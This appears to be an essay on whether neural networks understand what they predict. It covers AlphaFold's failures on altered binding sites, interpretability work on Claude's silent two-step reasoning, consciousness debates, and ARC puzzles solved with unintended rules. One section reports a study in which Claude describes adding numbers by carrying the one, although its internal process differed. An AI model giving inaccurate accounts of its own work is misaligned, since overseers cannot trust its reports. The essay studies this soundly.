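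### What AlphaFold takes in and gives out

Protein structure prediction is the clearest case in which networks have succeeded at a hard scientific problem without stating an argument. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts the position of each atom from the amino acid sequence and gives a confidence score for each part of the structure. For many proteins, the prediction is nearly as accurate as an experiment.

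AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure without simulating how it folds. It relies heavily on related proteins from other species, which a search program finds in a database and lines up with the protein's amino acid sequence. Suppose that in most animals the 30th amino acid has a positive charge and the 85th a negative one, while in some fungi the charges are reversed. If two positions keep changing together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would disrupt the fold unless the other changed too. Thousands of such hints limit the possible shapes. AlphaFold can also use known structures of similar proteins as templates.

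AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including ligands, small molecules such as drugs that bind to a protein. It starts with atoms in random positions and moves them step by step towards a plausible arrangement. On a standard test, it placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms (slightly more than the length of a typical chemical bond) of their true positions. The best earlier method placed 38% that accurately.

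### Binding sites that should no longer bind

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) asked whether such accuracy comes from knowledge of how atoms attract and repel each other. They tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in CDK2 help hold it in place.

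The researchers made three versions of the protein, each with different replacements for the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP. The first replaced all of them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds the ATP. The second used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket. The third replaced each amino acid with one very different in size and polarity. The researchers also ran physical simulations to check whether ATP would leave. The table compares the simulations with the models' predictions.

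| Amino acids in the binding site | Probability that ATP stays, in simulations | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | All find the right site |
| All glycine | 42% | All leave ATP in place |
| All phenylalanine | 0% | Two leave ATP in the site, two move it only partly out |
| Dissimilar | 0% | All leave ATP in the site |

The glycine version is much weaker evidence than the other two, since the simulations suggest that ATP would often stay in place. In several predictions, atoms of the ATP and the protein also overlapped, which is physically impossible.

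Masters and colleagues then used AlphaFold 3 to predict 285 other complexes with the same three kinds of change. More than half of the ligands that it had placed correctly stayed where they were. Among the predictions in which AlphaFold 3 was most confident, 78% were correct for the original proteins, and between 42% and 52% still had the ligand in its original position after the changes. AlphaFold 3 thus moved the ligand in many cases but not in many others, and its confidence scores didn't reliably distinguish the two. Masters and colleagues didn't simulate all these complexes, so some of the predictions that left the ligand in place may have been correct.

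Masters and colleagues also changed the ligand, with mixed results. They replaced ATP's negatively charged part with positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. With three such groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partly out of the pocket, but the other two models hardly moved it. They also attached methyl groups to a sugar molecule one at a time. Methyl groups are small and can't form the bonds that hold the sugar in place. Chai-1 moved the sugar away after the first methyl group, which Masters and colleagues count as the expected response. But their simulations suggest that the sugar stays 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% with two. AlphaFold 3 moved the sugar out gradually, so it may have come closer to the physics.

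Masters and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because the search for related proteins probably returns the same results after the changes as before. The altered CDK2 still resembles the original in hundreds of other positions, so much of the input still suggests a protein that binds ATP. This explanation is plausible but does little to excuse the mistake, because the changed amino acids are in the input too, and someone who knew that two atoms can't occupy the same place would have noticed them. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports a similar problem in predicting the shape of the protein itself.

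The test is unfair in one respect, because the models must place the ligand somewhere even if it wouldn't bind at all, and can indicate uncertainty only through a low confidence score. A fairer test would include "does not bind" as a possible output.

### Newer models

Boltz-2, a successor to one of the four models, also estimates how strongly a ligand binds. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports that it is better than older methods at distinguishing molecules that bind from those that don't. Yet its estimates hardly change when researchers alter key amino acids in the binding site or when the ligand is in the wrong position. According to *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)*, Boltz-2 does better on molecules that resemble those in its training data.

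The researcher Xi Chen noticed that a database used to train Boltz-2 had swapped the values for how strongly a certain molecule binds to two proteins. Boltz-2 did not repeat the error, which Chen took as a sign that it had learned physics. But a model that merely averaged over similar molecules could also have ignored a single error.

Tests on new structures show that these models do more than recall what they have seen. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 on ligands whose positions in a coronavirus protein became known only after the models' training data ended. Each model placed more than half of the ligands within 2 ångströms of those positions. The models did not predict how the protein changes shape to fit some ligands, for example by opening a large loop.

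Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, mapped the range of structures that Boltz-2 can produce, including very rare ones. In experiments, chignolin, a tiny artificial protein, is unfolded about 45% of the time, but Boltz-2 produces anything other than the folded shape in only 0.0025% of cases. The model strongly favours the kind of shape that experimenters record and publish, which makes up most of its training data.

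In another of Hasyim's tests, Boltz-2 answered a what-if question well. The protein p38α has two pockets, and a compound called 4-FPP can bind in either. Given 4-FPP alone, Boltz-2 almost always put it in the main pocket. When Hasyim added a second drug that binds in the main pocket, Boltz-2 put that drug there and moved 4-FPP to the other pocket in 99.99% of cases. A physical calculation roughly agreed with Boltz-2 about how hard it is for 4-FPP to slide out of that other pocket. However, Boltz-2's training data included a structure with 4-FPP and a closely related drug in these positions, so it may have memorised the arrangement. Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 has both learned some physics and memorised structures.

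*Boltz-Perturb* gives a more optimistic explanation for wrong placements. It reports that Boltz-2 already represents the correct ligand positions as plausible, but often fails to reach them when it generates a structure. Adding noise during generation is meant to help it sample more positions. This could explain why a model misses a physically possible position, but it explains less well why the models produced physically impossible arrangements in the altered binding sites.

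### How much physics is enough?

For many uses, it doesn't matter whether a model has learned the physics. Stratos Idreos told the Harvard Gazette that specialised models might find cures for rare diseases without knowing what a disease is, which would certainly be useful. *PoseX* (2025) found that networks now correctly predict how ligands bind more often than physics-based methods do, and that a short physical calculation afterwards removes most of the overlaps between atoms. A chemist can therefore combine the two even if the network hasn't learned that atoms can't overlap.

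But it is hard for a model to be useful in new cases without capturing the physics. Drug designers often ask about molecules that nobody has made, or about mutations that might stop a drug from working. Woodward associated such what-if questions with explanation. A model that still places a drug in its binding site however the site is changed would miss a mutation that makes the drug useless.

If understanding requires right answers to such questions outside the training data, as Vafa's standard implies, the orbit network and the protein models understand little of the physics. But the standard can't require every answer to be right. Newton's law gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, an error that physicists could explain only with Einstein's theory of gravity. Nobody concludes from this that Newton didn't understand planetary motion, because his law explained an enormous range of cases with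 the same few quantities.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, therefore treats understanding as a matter of degree. On his account, a system understands a property of its target if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, corresponds stably to the target, supports reliable predictions and is more compact than a list of the data. Freeborn argues that deep-learning systems often meet these conditions, but that their understanding is "fractured". It consists of many pieces that work locally, often in terms that don't match the domain's natural quantities, with few general principles to connect them.

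This fits the protein models well. They have learned which positions in a protein tend to touch and, to some extent, how charges affect binding, but they don't apply even the simplest physical constraints everywhere. But "partial understanding" could describe any mixture of successes and failures, including those of Bode's pattern, which was right about Uranus and wrong about Neptune. Freeborn's view is definite only if it specifies which regularities a model has captured and where they stop working. Masters and colleagues' altered binding sites and Hasyim's maps provide some of that detail. On present evidence, partial and uneven understanding describes the protein models better than either full understanding or none.

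### Understanding through a model

Whether a model understands a phenomenon is a separate question from whether scientists can understand it better by using the model. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that scientists can gain understanding from a network even if they can't follow how it works. In her view, the main obstacle is usually a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity.

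Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, is more cautious. He asks whether a scientist who learns from a network that something is true thereby understands why it is true. One of his examples is a set of networks that forecast global weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their developers used hardly any knowledge of the weather to build them. If the networks predict a storm, the scientist has good reason to expect one but still doesn't know why it is coming.

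According to Beisbart, a person needs three things to understand why something happens: a largely correct explanation, a good reason to accept it and the ability to work with it, for instance by answering what-if questions. A network could provide all this only if it contained an explanation, and scientists usually can't tell whether it does. Beisbart treats an explanation as an argument that leads to a statement of what happened. So on his account, people need something like a propositional argument to understand why something happens, even if they don't need one to predict it.

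He accepts that scientists can still use networks to find information for their own explanations. Suppose a drug stops working against a mutated virus. A biologist looks at AlphaFold's predicted structure of the viral protein and sees that the mutated amino acid lies in the pocket where the drug binds. She can argue that the drug no longer fits because the new amino acid is larger and takes up space the drug needs. She took one premise, the shape of the pocket, from AlphaFold and supplied the rest herself. She understands why the drug failed, even if AlphaFold would still place the drug in the blocked pocket.

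If Liu and colleagues are right, their Newtonian network does calculate a force, but it doesn't output a law, and they found the force only because they already knew what to look for. Someone who had never heard of Newton could use the same network to predict orbits for years without learning anything about gravity.

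## A language model that answers a two-step question silently

Unlike the orbit network, a language model can put almost anything into words, but it often gives an answer without stating the step that leads to it. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

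Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a person would probably first identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. The model might take the same two steps without writing them down. Or it might have been trained on so many texts that mention webs, legs and the number eight together that it produces the answer without identifying the spider first. The answer is the same either way, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out how it got there.

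### Finding the spider

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for such missing steps in Anthropic's models. They used a method they call the Jacobian lens, which turns the activations at any layer into a ranked list of words.

A Jacobian is a table of small effects. Here, each entry says how much one number in the final layer changes when one number in an earlier layer changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues measured how the activations at one token affect the final layer at that token and at every later one. They then averaged these effects over many positions in a thousand passages of ordinary text:

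J = average of (change in the final layer, now or later ÷ change in this layer).

The model already has a fixed table, W, that converts the final layer's activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. To read the activations h at an earlier layer, the researchers compute

word scores = W × (J × h),

with a rescaling before the last multiplication, and sort the words by score.

Averaging separates a concept from its use in one particular prompt. In the prompt about webs, strengthening the representation of "spider" makes the model more likely to write "8". Averaged over a thousand unrelated passages, the effect is mostly to make the model more likely to write "spider" at some later point. A word near the top of the list is therefore one the model is disposed to write if the context calls for it, not necessarily the next word. An older method, the tuned lens, learns a similar table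 but is trained to match the model's final output, and it tends to show the answer at every layer and miss the intermediate steps.

For the prompt about webs, "spider" appears in the list in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues also told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Halfway through the sentence, the list contained "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although the model wrote only the sentence. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order. In roughly the first third of the layers, however, the lists are mostly noise, and even in later layers some contain words the researchers can't make sense of.

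### Swapping the spider for an ant

"Spider" could be leftover information that the model never uses, like the values that some probes pick up. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a causal intervention. Each word in the list corresponds to a direction in the activations, so they measured how much of the activations lay along the "spider" direction (s) and how much along the "ant" direction (a). They then exchanged the two amounts:

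new h = old h + (a − s) × spider direction + (s − a) × ant direction.

For example, 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" in the activations would become 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", with everything else unchanged. After this swap, the model answered "6".

The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

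The "ant" direction might contain a little of the answer "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves, "8" for "6", and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept worked about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it works out "8".

One concept can also serve several questions. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes four prompts that ask for the capital, language, continent and currency of France. When the same swap replaced the concept "France" with "China" in each, the model answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one swap should not have changed all four answers. But in a larger test with countries,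 months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, and most failures occurred where the original concept had been only weakly present in the list.

Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activations that a few of these word directions can capture the J-space. To represent each intermediate concept without the lens, they averaged the activations from prompts that implied it in different ways. The J-space accounted for only 10–15% of the variation in that average, but swapping just this part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the rest changed it in 28%. When they held the concept's J-space part fixed while swapping the rest, the answer changed in only 6%.

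Anthropic published invited responses from outside researchers as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one, Neel Nanda, whose work on modular addition and Othello appears above, considers another way a model might name the capital of the country that makes champagne. It might combine a general "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital city and get Paris without identifying France as the country. If so, swapping the answer should work about as well as swapping the country in the same layers. In Claude, swapping the country worked better, so Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely there.

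It may be right for some other models. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model with public weights. They reproduced some of the results, but on two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Their tests with arithmetic and poetry failed, perhaps because they made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. Nanda is still convinced that models have some internal working memory for intermediate results, and that the J-space approximates it.

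### What the model can do without these concepts

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At every token, over a range of layers, they removed the ten most active word directions, except those for words the model was likely to write next. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Sonnet 4.5 could still write fluently, tell positive from negative reviews, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before.

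The model kept only part of its factual recall. It could still choose the right fact from a list, but it did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 when it had to produce the answers to trivia questions itself. Its translation and sonnet writing declined similarly. Its performance on school mathematics problems declined much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

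The clearest evidence that only some tasks depend on the word list comes from a Spanish passage that never names its language. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the list and asked which language the passage was in, Sonnet 4.5 answered "French". Asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and asked for the country's currency before the euro, it changed from the peseta to the franc. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the text. "Spanish" was in the word list about equally often in all these tasks, including the two that did not depend on it.

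In another test, the model continued a text with lines of about equal length, which requires keeping track of how many characters a line contains. No numbers appeared in the list as it wrote, but they did when it was asked how long the lines were and answered "46". Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not change where the model broke its lines. This resembles Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Knowing how to end a line in the right place and knowing that it has 46 characters both use the same information, but in this model only the second requires it in a form that the model can report.

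Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a task needs the J-space when the model must pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the prompt requires. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks these are, and they don't know what brings a concept into the J-space.

### How general are the silent steps?

The spider question needs only one intermediate concept. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied factual questions with up to four steps, using two older and smaller models, GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B. To read an activation, they copied it into another prompt and let the model continue. If a model looks up one fact after another, the first intermediate fact should become readable in an earlier layer than the final answer. This held for two-step questions. But in the four-step questions that Llama3 answered correctly, the final answer became readable at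 the end of the question at about layer 4 on average, while the first intermediate fact became readable, at the name where the question started, only between layers 5 and 6.

They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select from them. Their interventions suggest that the early trace of the answer works somewhat like a hunch, and that this effect is stronger in the weaker model and in longer questions. This is compatible with Opus 4.5 working through its sum in order, because a question about an author's home country contains words that hint at the country's capital, while (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 gives little hint of 49 until someone has worked out 21 and 42.

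Silent two-step reasoning also seems hard to learn. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, the largest with eight billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. In one test, the prompt gave three people's birth years and then said that each of three others, including Bob, was born in the same year as one of them. The models had to complete "Bob was born in the year of" without writing anything first. Guessing among the three years is right 33% of the time, and nearly all the models scored within five points of that. Only the largest transformers did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when Allen-Zhu spread 500 tokens of unrelated text between the statements.

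All the models could repeat a birth year that a short prompt stated directly, so the extra step caused the failures. These failures don't contradict Claude's success, because the test puts the facts in the prompt, while the spider question requires facts from training. Allen-Zhu also expects that larger models may learn the skill. Still, a model can use language fluently without having this ability.

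A model's training text may matter even more than its size. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer, a friend and an enemy. They trained small language models on biographies of all these people. For some of them, the training text also included two-step statements, such as one giving the birthday of a person's friend without naming the friend.

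The researchers then fine-tuned the models on two-step questions about some of these people. The best model correctly answered 78% of such questions about others who had appeared in two-step statements. For people who had appeared only in biographies, it answered only 1% correctly, although it got 87% of single facts about them right. Two-step statements that named the friend did not help by themselves. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned links for particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. They don't expect increasing model size alone to change this, because earlier studies found similar failures in much larger models.

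This limits what the swaps in Claude show. They are good evidence that the model uses "spider" or "France" to reach an answer. But ordinary text often mentions spiders, webs and eight legs together, and France with Paris, so the swaps leave open whether Claude could silently combine two facts that appeared only separately in its training text. People can do this easily. Someone who learns on Monday that her neighbour's best friend is called Ruth, and on Friday that Ruth was born in May, can say that her neighbour's best friend was born in May.

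### Words without sentences

These results make it harder to separate verbal from non-verbal reasoning, because the model writes nothing before its answer but could put the intermediate concept into words. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" was high on the list just before the answer, and after they swapped it for "rugby" the model named rugby. They also added "lightning" to the activations while the model read a question about whether someone had planted a thought in it. The model reported a thought about lightning without having written the word earlier in its reply.

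A language model therefore comes closer than Leela's network to meeting McDowell's standard, which requires a player to be able to state her reason. In the experiments with sports and lightning, however, the model only named a concept and did not offer it as a reason.

The silent steps may also be less verbal than they look. The researchers built the lens from the model's vocabulary, so it can return only tokens and would miss a purely spatial idea or list it under the nearest word. It also works poorly for concepts that need several tokens, such as "prompt injection". When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the list contained the English word "big" as well as the Chinese answer. Swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" made the model answer with the Chinese for "long". So the model was using more than the words it was about to write, and "big" may be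 our best label for a concept that its languages share. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that language models tend to use such word-like states because they produce only words. If so, a model that also generates images might develop a visual equivalent.

A list of concepts is not a proposition. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" are neither true nor false, and the same list would fit both "a spider has eight legs" and "eight spiders have legs". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and think the model may bind its concepts together in ways the lens can't detect. To find a proposition, researchers would have to look for states that distinguish "the spider ate the ant" from "the ant ate the spider". They would also have to show that reversing the roles inside the model, while still representing both animals, changes its later answers to match.

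In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache see a hint of something symbolic in the lens readings, which peak sharply at a few words. They would expect such peaks from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. But even if the model does use something like symbols, they would need some grammar to form a sentence.

The silent steps are even further from a propositional argument. "Spider" is at least a trace of the premise that the animal is a spider. The other premise, that spiders have eight legs, need not be present as a separate state. It may exist only in the way the model gets from "spider" to "8", like one of Ryle's rails. Still, changing the concept changes the answer, as changing the premise would. That is enough to count as inference on a broad definition but, as with the chess network, not as a bare inferential transition.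 It also doesn't refute the view that language models think by association, because "China" and "capital" could be two cues that together bring up "Beijing".

### Access and experience

Gurnee and colleagues took the name "global workspace" from a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed and Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace where all of these processes can use it.

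Dehaene and Naccache find many of the same features in the J-space. Its contents are available for report and for different kinds of reasoning, and routine processing mostly goes on without it. Its capacity is also limited. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, compared with the three or four items people can usually hold in mind. About 25 word directions are active at once, but many of them overlap in meaning. The differences Dehaene and Naccache stress are that activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, which a forward pass lacks, and that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its own past.

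All this concerns the availability of information, which Block calls access consciousness. Whether it feels like anything to be the model is a separate question. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on it, and Anthropic states that the results don't show whether Claude feels anything. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question to disappear once scientists understand access well enough.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, disagree in their part of the *External commentary*. They call the findings the most significant evidence of consciousness yet found inside a language model, but remain very uncertain whether the model has experiences. In people, a workspace may separate conscious from unconscious states only because people already meet another condition, such as having a living body. They also doubt that the evidence shows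 a single workspace, because the concepts might affect the rest of the model by many unrelated routes.

When the researchers suppressed part of the J-space, Claude's descriptions of its own experience became flat and mechanical, and so did its descriptions of a person waiting by the phone for news they dread. The suppression therefore changed how the model writes about experience in general, which is not evidence that the model has experiences.

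### Carrying the one

A model that can report a concept may still be unable to report how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how an earlier Claude model adds 36 and 59. It uses parallel paths, one that estimates the total and another that uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a rough estimate is enough to settle on 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model responded that it had added 6 and 9, carried the one and added the tens.

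That is the method schools teach, and the model was presumably trained on many explanations of it. Dehaene and Naccache compare the mismatch with the false accounts that people often give of their own thinking. In a well-known case that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, they praised features such as the knit, and almost all denied that the position could have influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice with reasons that would plausibly lead anyone to make it, without having observed what led them to it.

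In a later experiment on what psychologists call choice blindness, people looked at photographs of two faces and picked the one they found more attractive, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice, and explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected.

People are better at describing slow, step-by-step reasoning. Someone who multiplies 17 by 6 in her head can say that she added 60 and 42, but not how she remembered that 7 × 6 is 42. Something similar may be true of Claude. In the longer sum, 21 and 42 appeared among the concepts that Claude can report, but it may be as unable to report how it adds 4 and 17 as it is to report the two paths it uses to add 36 and 59.

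A false explanation is good evidence that the explainer did not get it by observing the process, so asking a model for its reasons is an unreliable way to find out how it works. But a false explanation doesn't show that the answer was a guess or that no inference led to it. Combining an estimate with the correct last digit is a sound way to add, whatever the model says afterwards. The shoppers' choices had a less sound basis, because the position of the stockings was no reason to prefer them. The model didn't reach 95 by carrying the one, as it claimed, but that method is also sound, and anyone who doubts the answer can check it that way.

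## Abstract puzzles: right answers with a wrong rule or none

Claude's false account of carrying the one did no harm, but a false account matters more when the task is to find a rule. In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to measure how well a person or program can learn something new from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and the rules rely only on basic ideas such as objects, numbers, and whether one thing is inside or above another.

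Here is a very small puzzle of this kind. Language models usually receive the colours as numbers, so the table gives both.

| | Colours | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | blue, grey, cyan → grey | 1 5 8 → 5 |
| Example 2 | red, red, magenta, green, green → magenta | 2 2 6 3 3 → 6 |
| New grid | green, yellow, brown → ? | 3 4 9 → ? |

The obvious rule is "keep the middle cell", which gives yellow. But a second rule also fits both examples: find the numbers that occur least often and take the second smallest of them, or the only one if there is just one. In the first example all three numbers occur once, and the second smallest is 5. In the second example only 6 occurs once. For the new grid this rule gives 4, which is also yellow. If the new grid were orange, yellow and brown (7 4 9), the first rule would still give yellow, but the second would give orange.

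Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave almost exactly this second rule for a real puzzle about middles, and its grid was correct. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found the rule because they asked the model for it, whereas most ARC tests check only the grid.

### Correct grids with unintended rules

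Right answers that come from a shortcut are an old problem. In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof, but he was reacting to small movements his questioners unknowingly made when he reached the right number. He failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who worked on the 2025 study at the Santa Fe Institute, discusses a horse like this as a cautionary tale in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). The second pair of cups in the experiments with children and apes was also meant to rule out simpler explanations.

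Beger, Mitchell and their colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles that each focus on one concept, such as "inside and outside". *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced the set and noted that ARC itself might be too hard to be useful for research. They gave 480 of these tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for both a grid and a rule. They sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that didn't fit the examples at all. They compared the models' answers with those people had given in the 2023 study. The table shows the results for models that received the puzzles as text and could run short programs.

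| | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended rule | Correct grids with a rule that doesn't fit the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 21% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 10% | 9% |
| People | 73% | 3% | 4% |

The last two columns are shares of the correct grids. o3's grids were correct slightly more often than people's, but about 27% of its correct grids came without the intended rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain because 19% of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify.

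Many of the unintended rules used surface features. In one puzzle, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes, but Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This works in the examples, but it would fail if the bottom shape were barely covered or the top one had gaps. In a puzzle about above and below, o3 relied on which colour had the higher number. In another puzzle, the only two plausible answers were a line at the top and a line on the right, so a model with the wrong rule would still be right about half the time.

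An unintended rule isn't necessarily a mistake. Claude's rule for the puzzle about middles takes more steps than the intended one, and applying it to get the answer looks like reasoning, broadly defined. But the rule doesn't use the concept of a middle, so it will fail on grids that a person would find just as easy. The study is therefore better evidence against understanding than against reasoning.

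It is also unclear whether the models used the rules they stated. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the model's grid in over 90% of cases, but a match doesn't show that the model used the rule. When Claude said it had carried the one, its explanation also matched its answer, though it hadn't added that way. The comparison with people is not quite fair either, because people saw coloured pictures while the models saw numbers. Nobody has tested whether people given the numbers would use similar shortcuts.

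A further experiment avoids the first problem because it doesn't depend on stated rules. The team replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. A newer model, GPT-5.2, solved about 79% of the original ARC puzzle set with digits and 65% with symbols. Some of its success therefore depended on the digits, perhaps because it had seen so many ARC puzzles written that way during training. The digits can't explain all of its success, since it still solved most of the puzzles without them.

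### The same puzzles as pictures

Grid accuracy can also make a model look worse than it is. When the models received the puzzles as images, o3 produced the correct grid for 29% of them but stated the intended rule for 40%. The figures were 7% and 14% for Claude, and 6% and 24% for Gemini. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, and a grid counts as wrong if even one cell differs.

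Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. A pupil who can multiply but misreads a 7 as a 1 will perform worse than her competence allows. The models' errors with images were partly of this kind, but with text, shortcuts raised their performance above their competence. Asking the models for the rule was useful because a score alone can't show either problem.

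### Small networks that revise their answers

Some networks solve ARC puzzles but can't state a rule because they have never learned a language. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, built one with 27 million parameters, far fewer than the billions in most language models. One part of the network updates its state often, and a second part updates slowly and guides the first. They trained it on about 1,000 examples for each kind of task. They argue that language is for communication and isn't the medium of thought, much as Fedorenko and colleagues concluded from research on the brain.

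Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, got better results with an even simpler design, the Tiny Recursive Model. It has a single network of two layers and 5 to 7 million parameters, and works with three sets of numbers: the puzzle x, its current answer y, and a set of working notes z. In each round it computes

z ← network(x, y, z), six times,

y ← network(y, z), once,

where the arrow means that the new value replaces the old one. So the network first revises its notes in light of the puzzle and its current answer, then revises the answer in light of the notes. Three rounds make up one step, and the model takes up to 16 steps, which adds up to 7 × 3 × 16 = 336 runs through the same two layers. During training it gets a correction after every step, so it learns to improve whatever answer it has at that point. Researchers can turn y into a readable grid at any time, but not z.

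The table compares both models with an ordinary network that answers in one pass. ARC-AGI-1 is the current name of the original ARC, and ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor.

| | Hard Sudokus | Hard mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, 27 million parameters | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 87.4% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |

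On ARC-AGI-1, both small models beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.0% at the time. But they are specialists. The version of the Tiny Recursive Model that did best on Sudokus solved none of the mazes, and the model's other scores came from a version with a different kind of layer.

Most of these models' success seems to come from revising their answers repeatedly. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an analysis of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests. Training the model to improve its answer over many steps, instead of one, raised its score from 19% to 39%. The division into a fast and a slow part, which Wang and colleagues modelled on the brain, added only about three points. In the Tiny Recursive Model, using four layers with fewer repetitions lowered the Sudoku score from 87.4% to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorise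 too much when they have so few examples, but has no theory to explain it.

The ARC scores also depend on a lot of preparation, whereas a person can see that the middle cell stays without any. The Tiny Recursive Model learns a separate set of numbers for each puzzle, is given up to 1,000 recoloured, rotated or shifted versions of it, and outputs the most common answer. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, trained the model on the examples from 1,600 new puzzles without these extra versions, and it got only 7.4% of the test grids right.

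### Is revising an answer reasoning?

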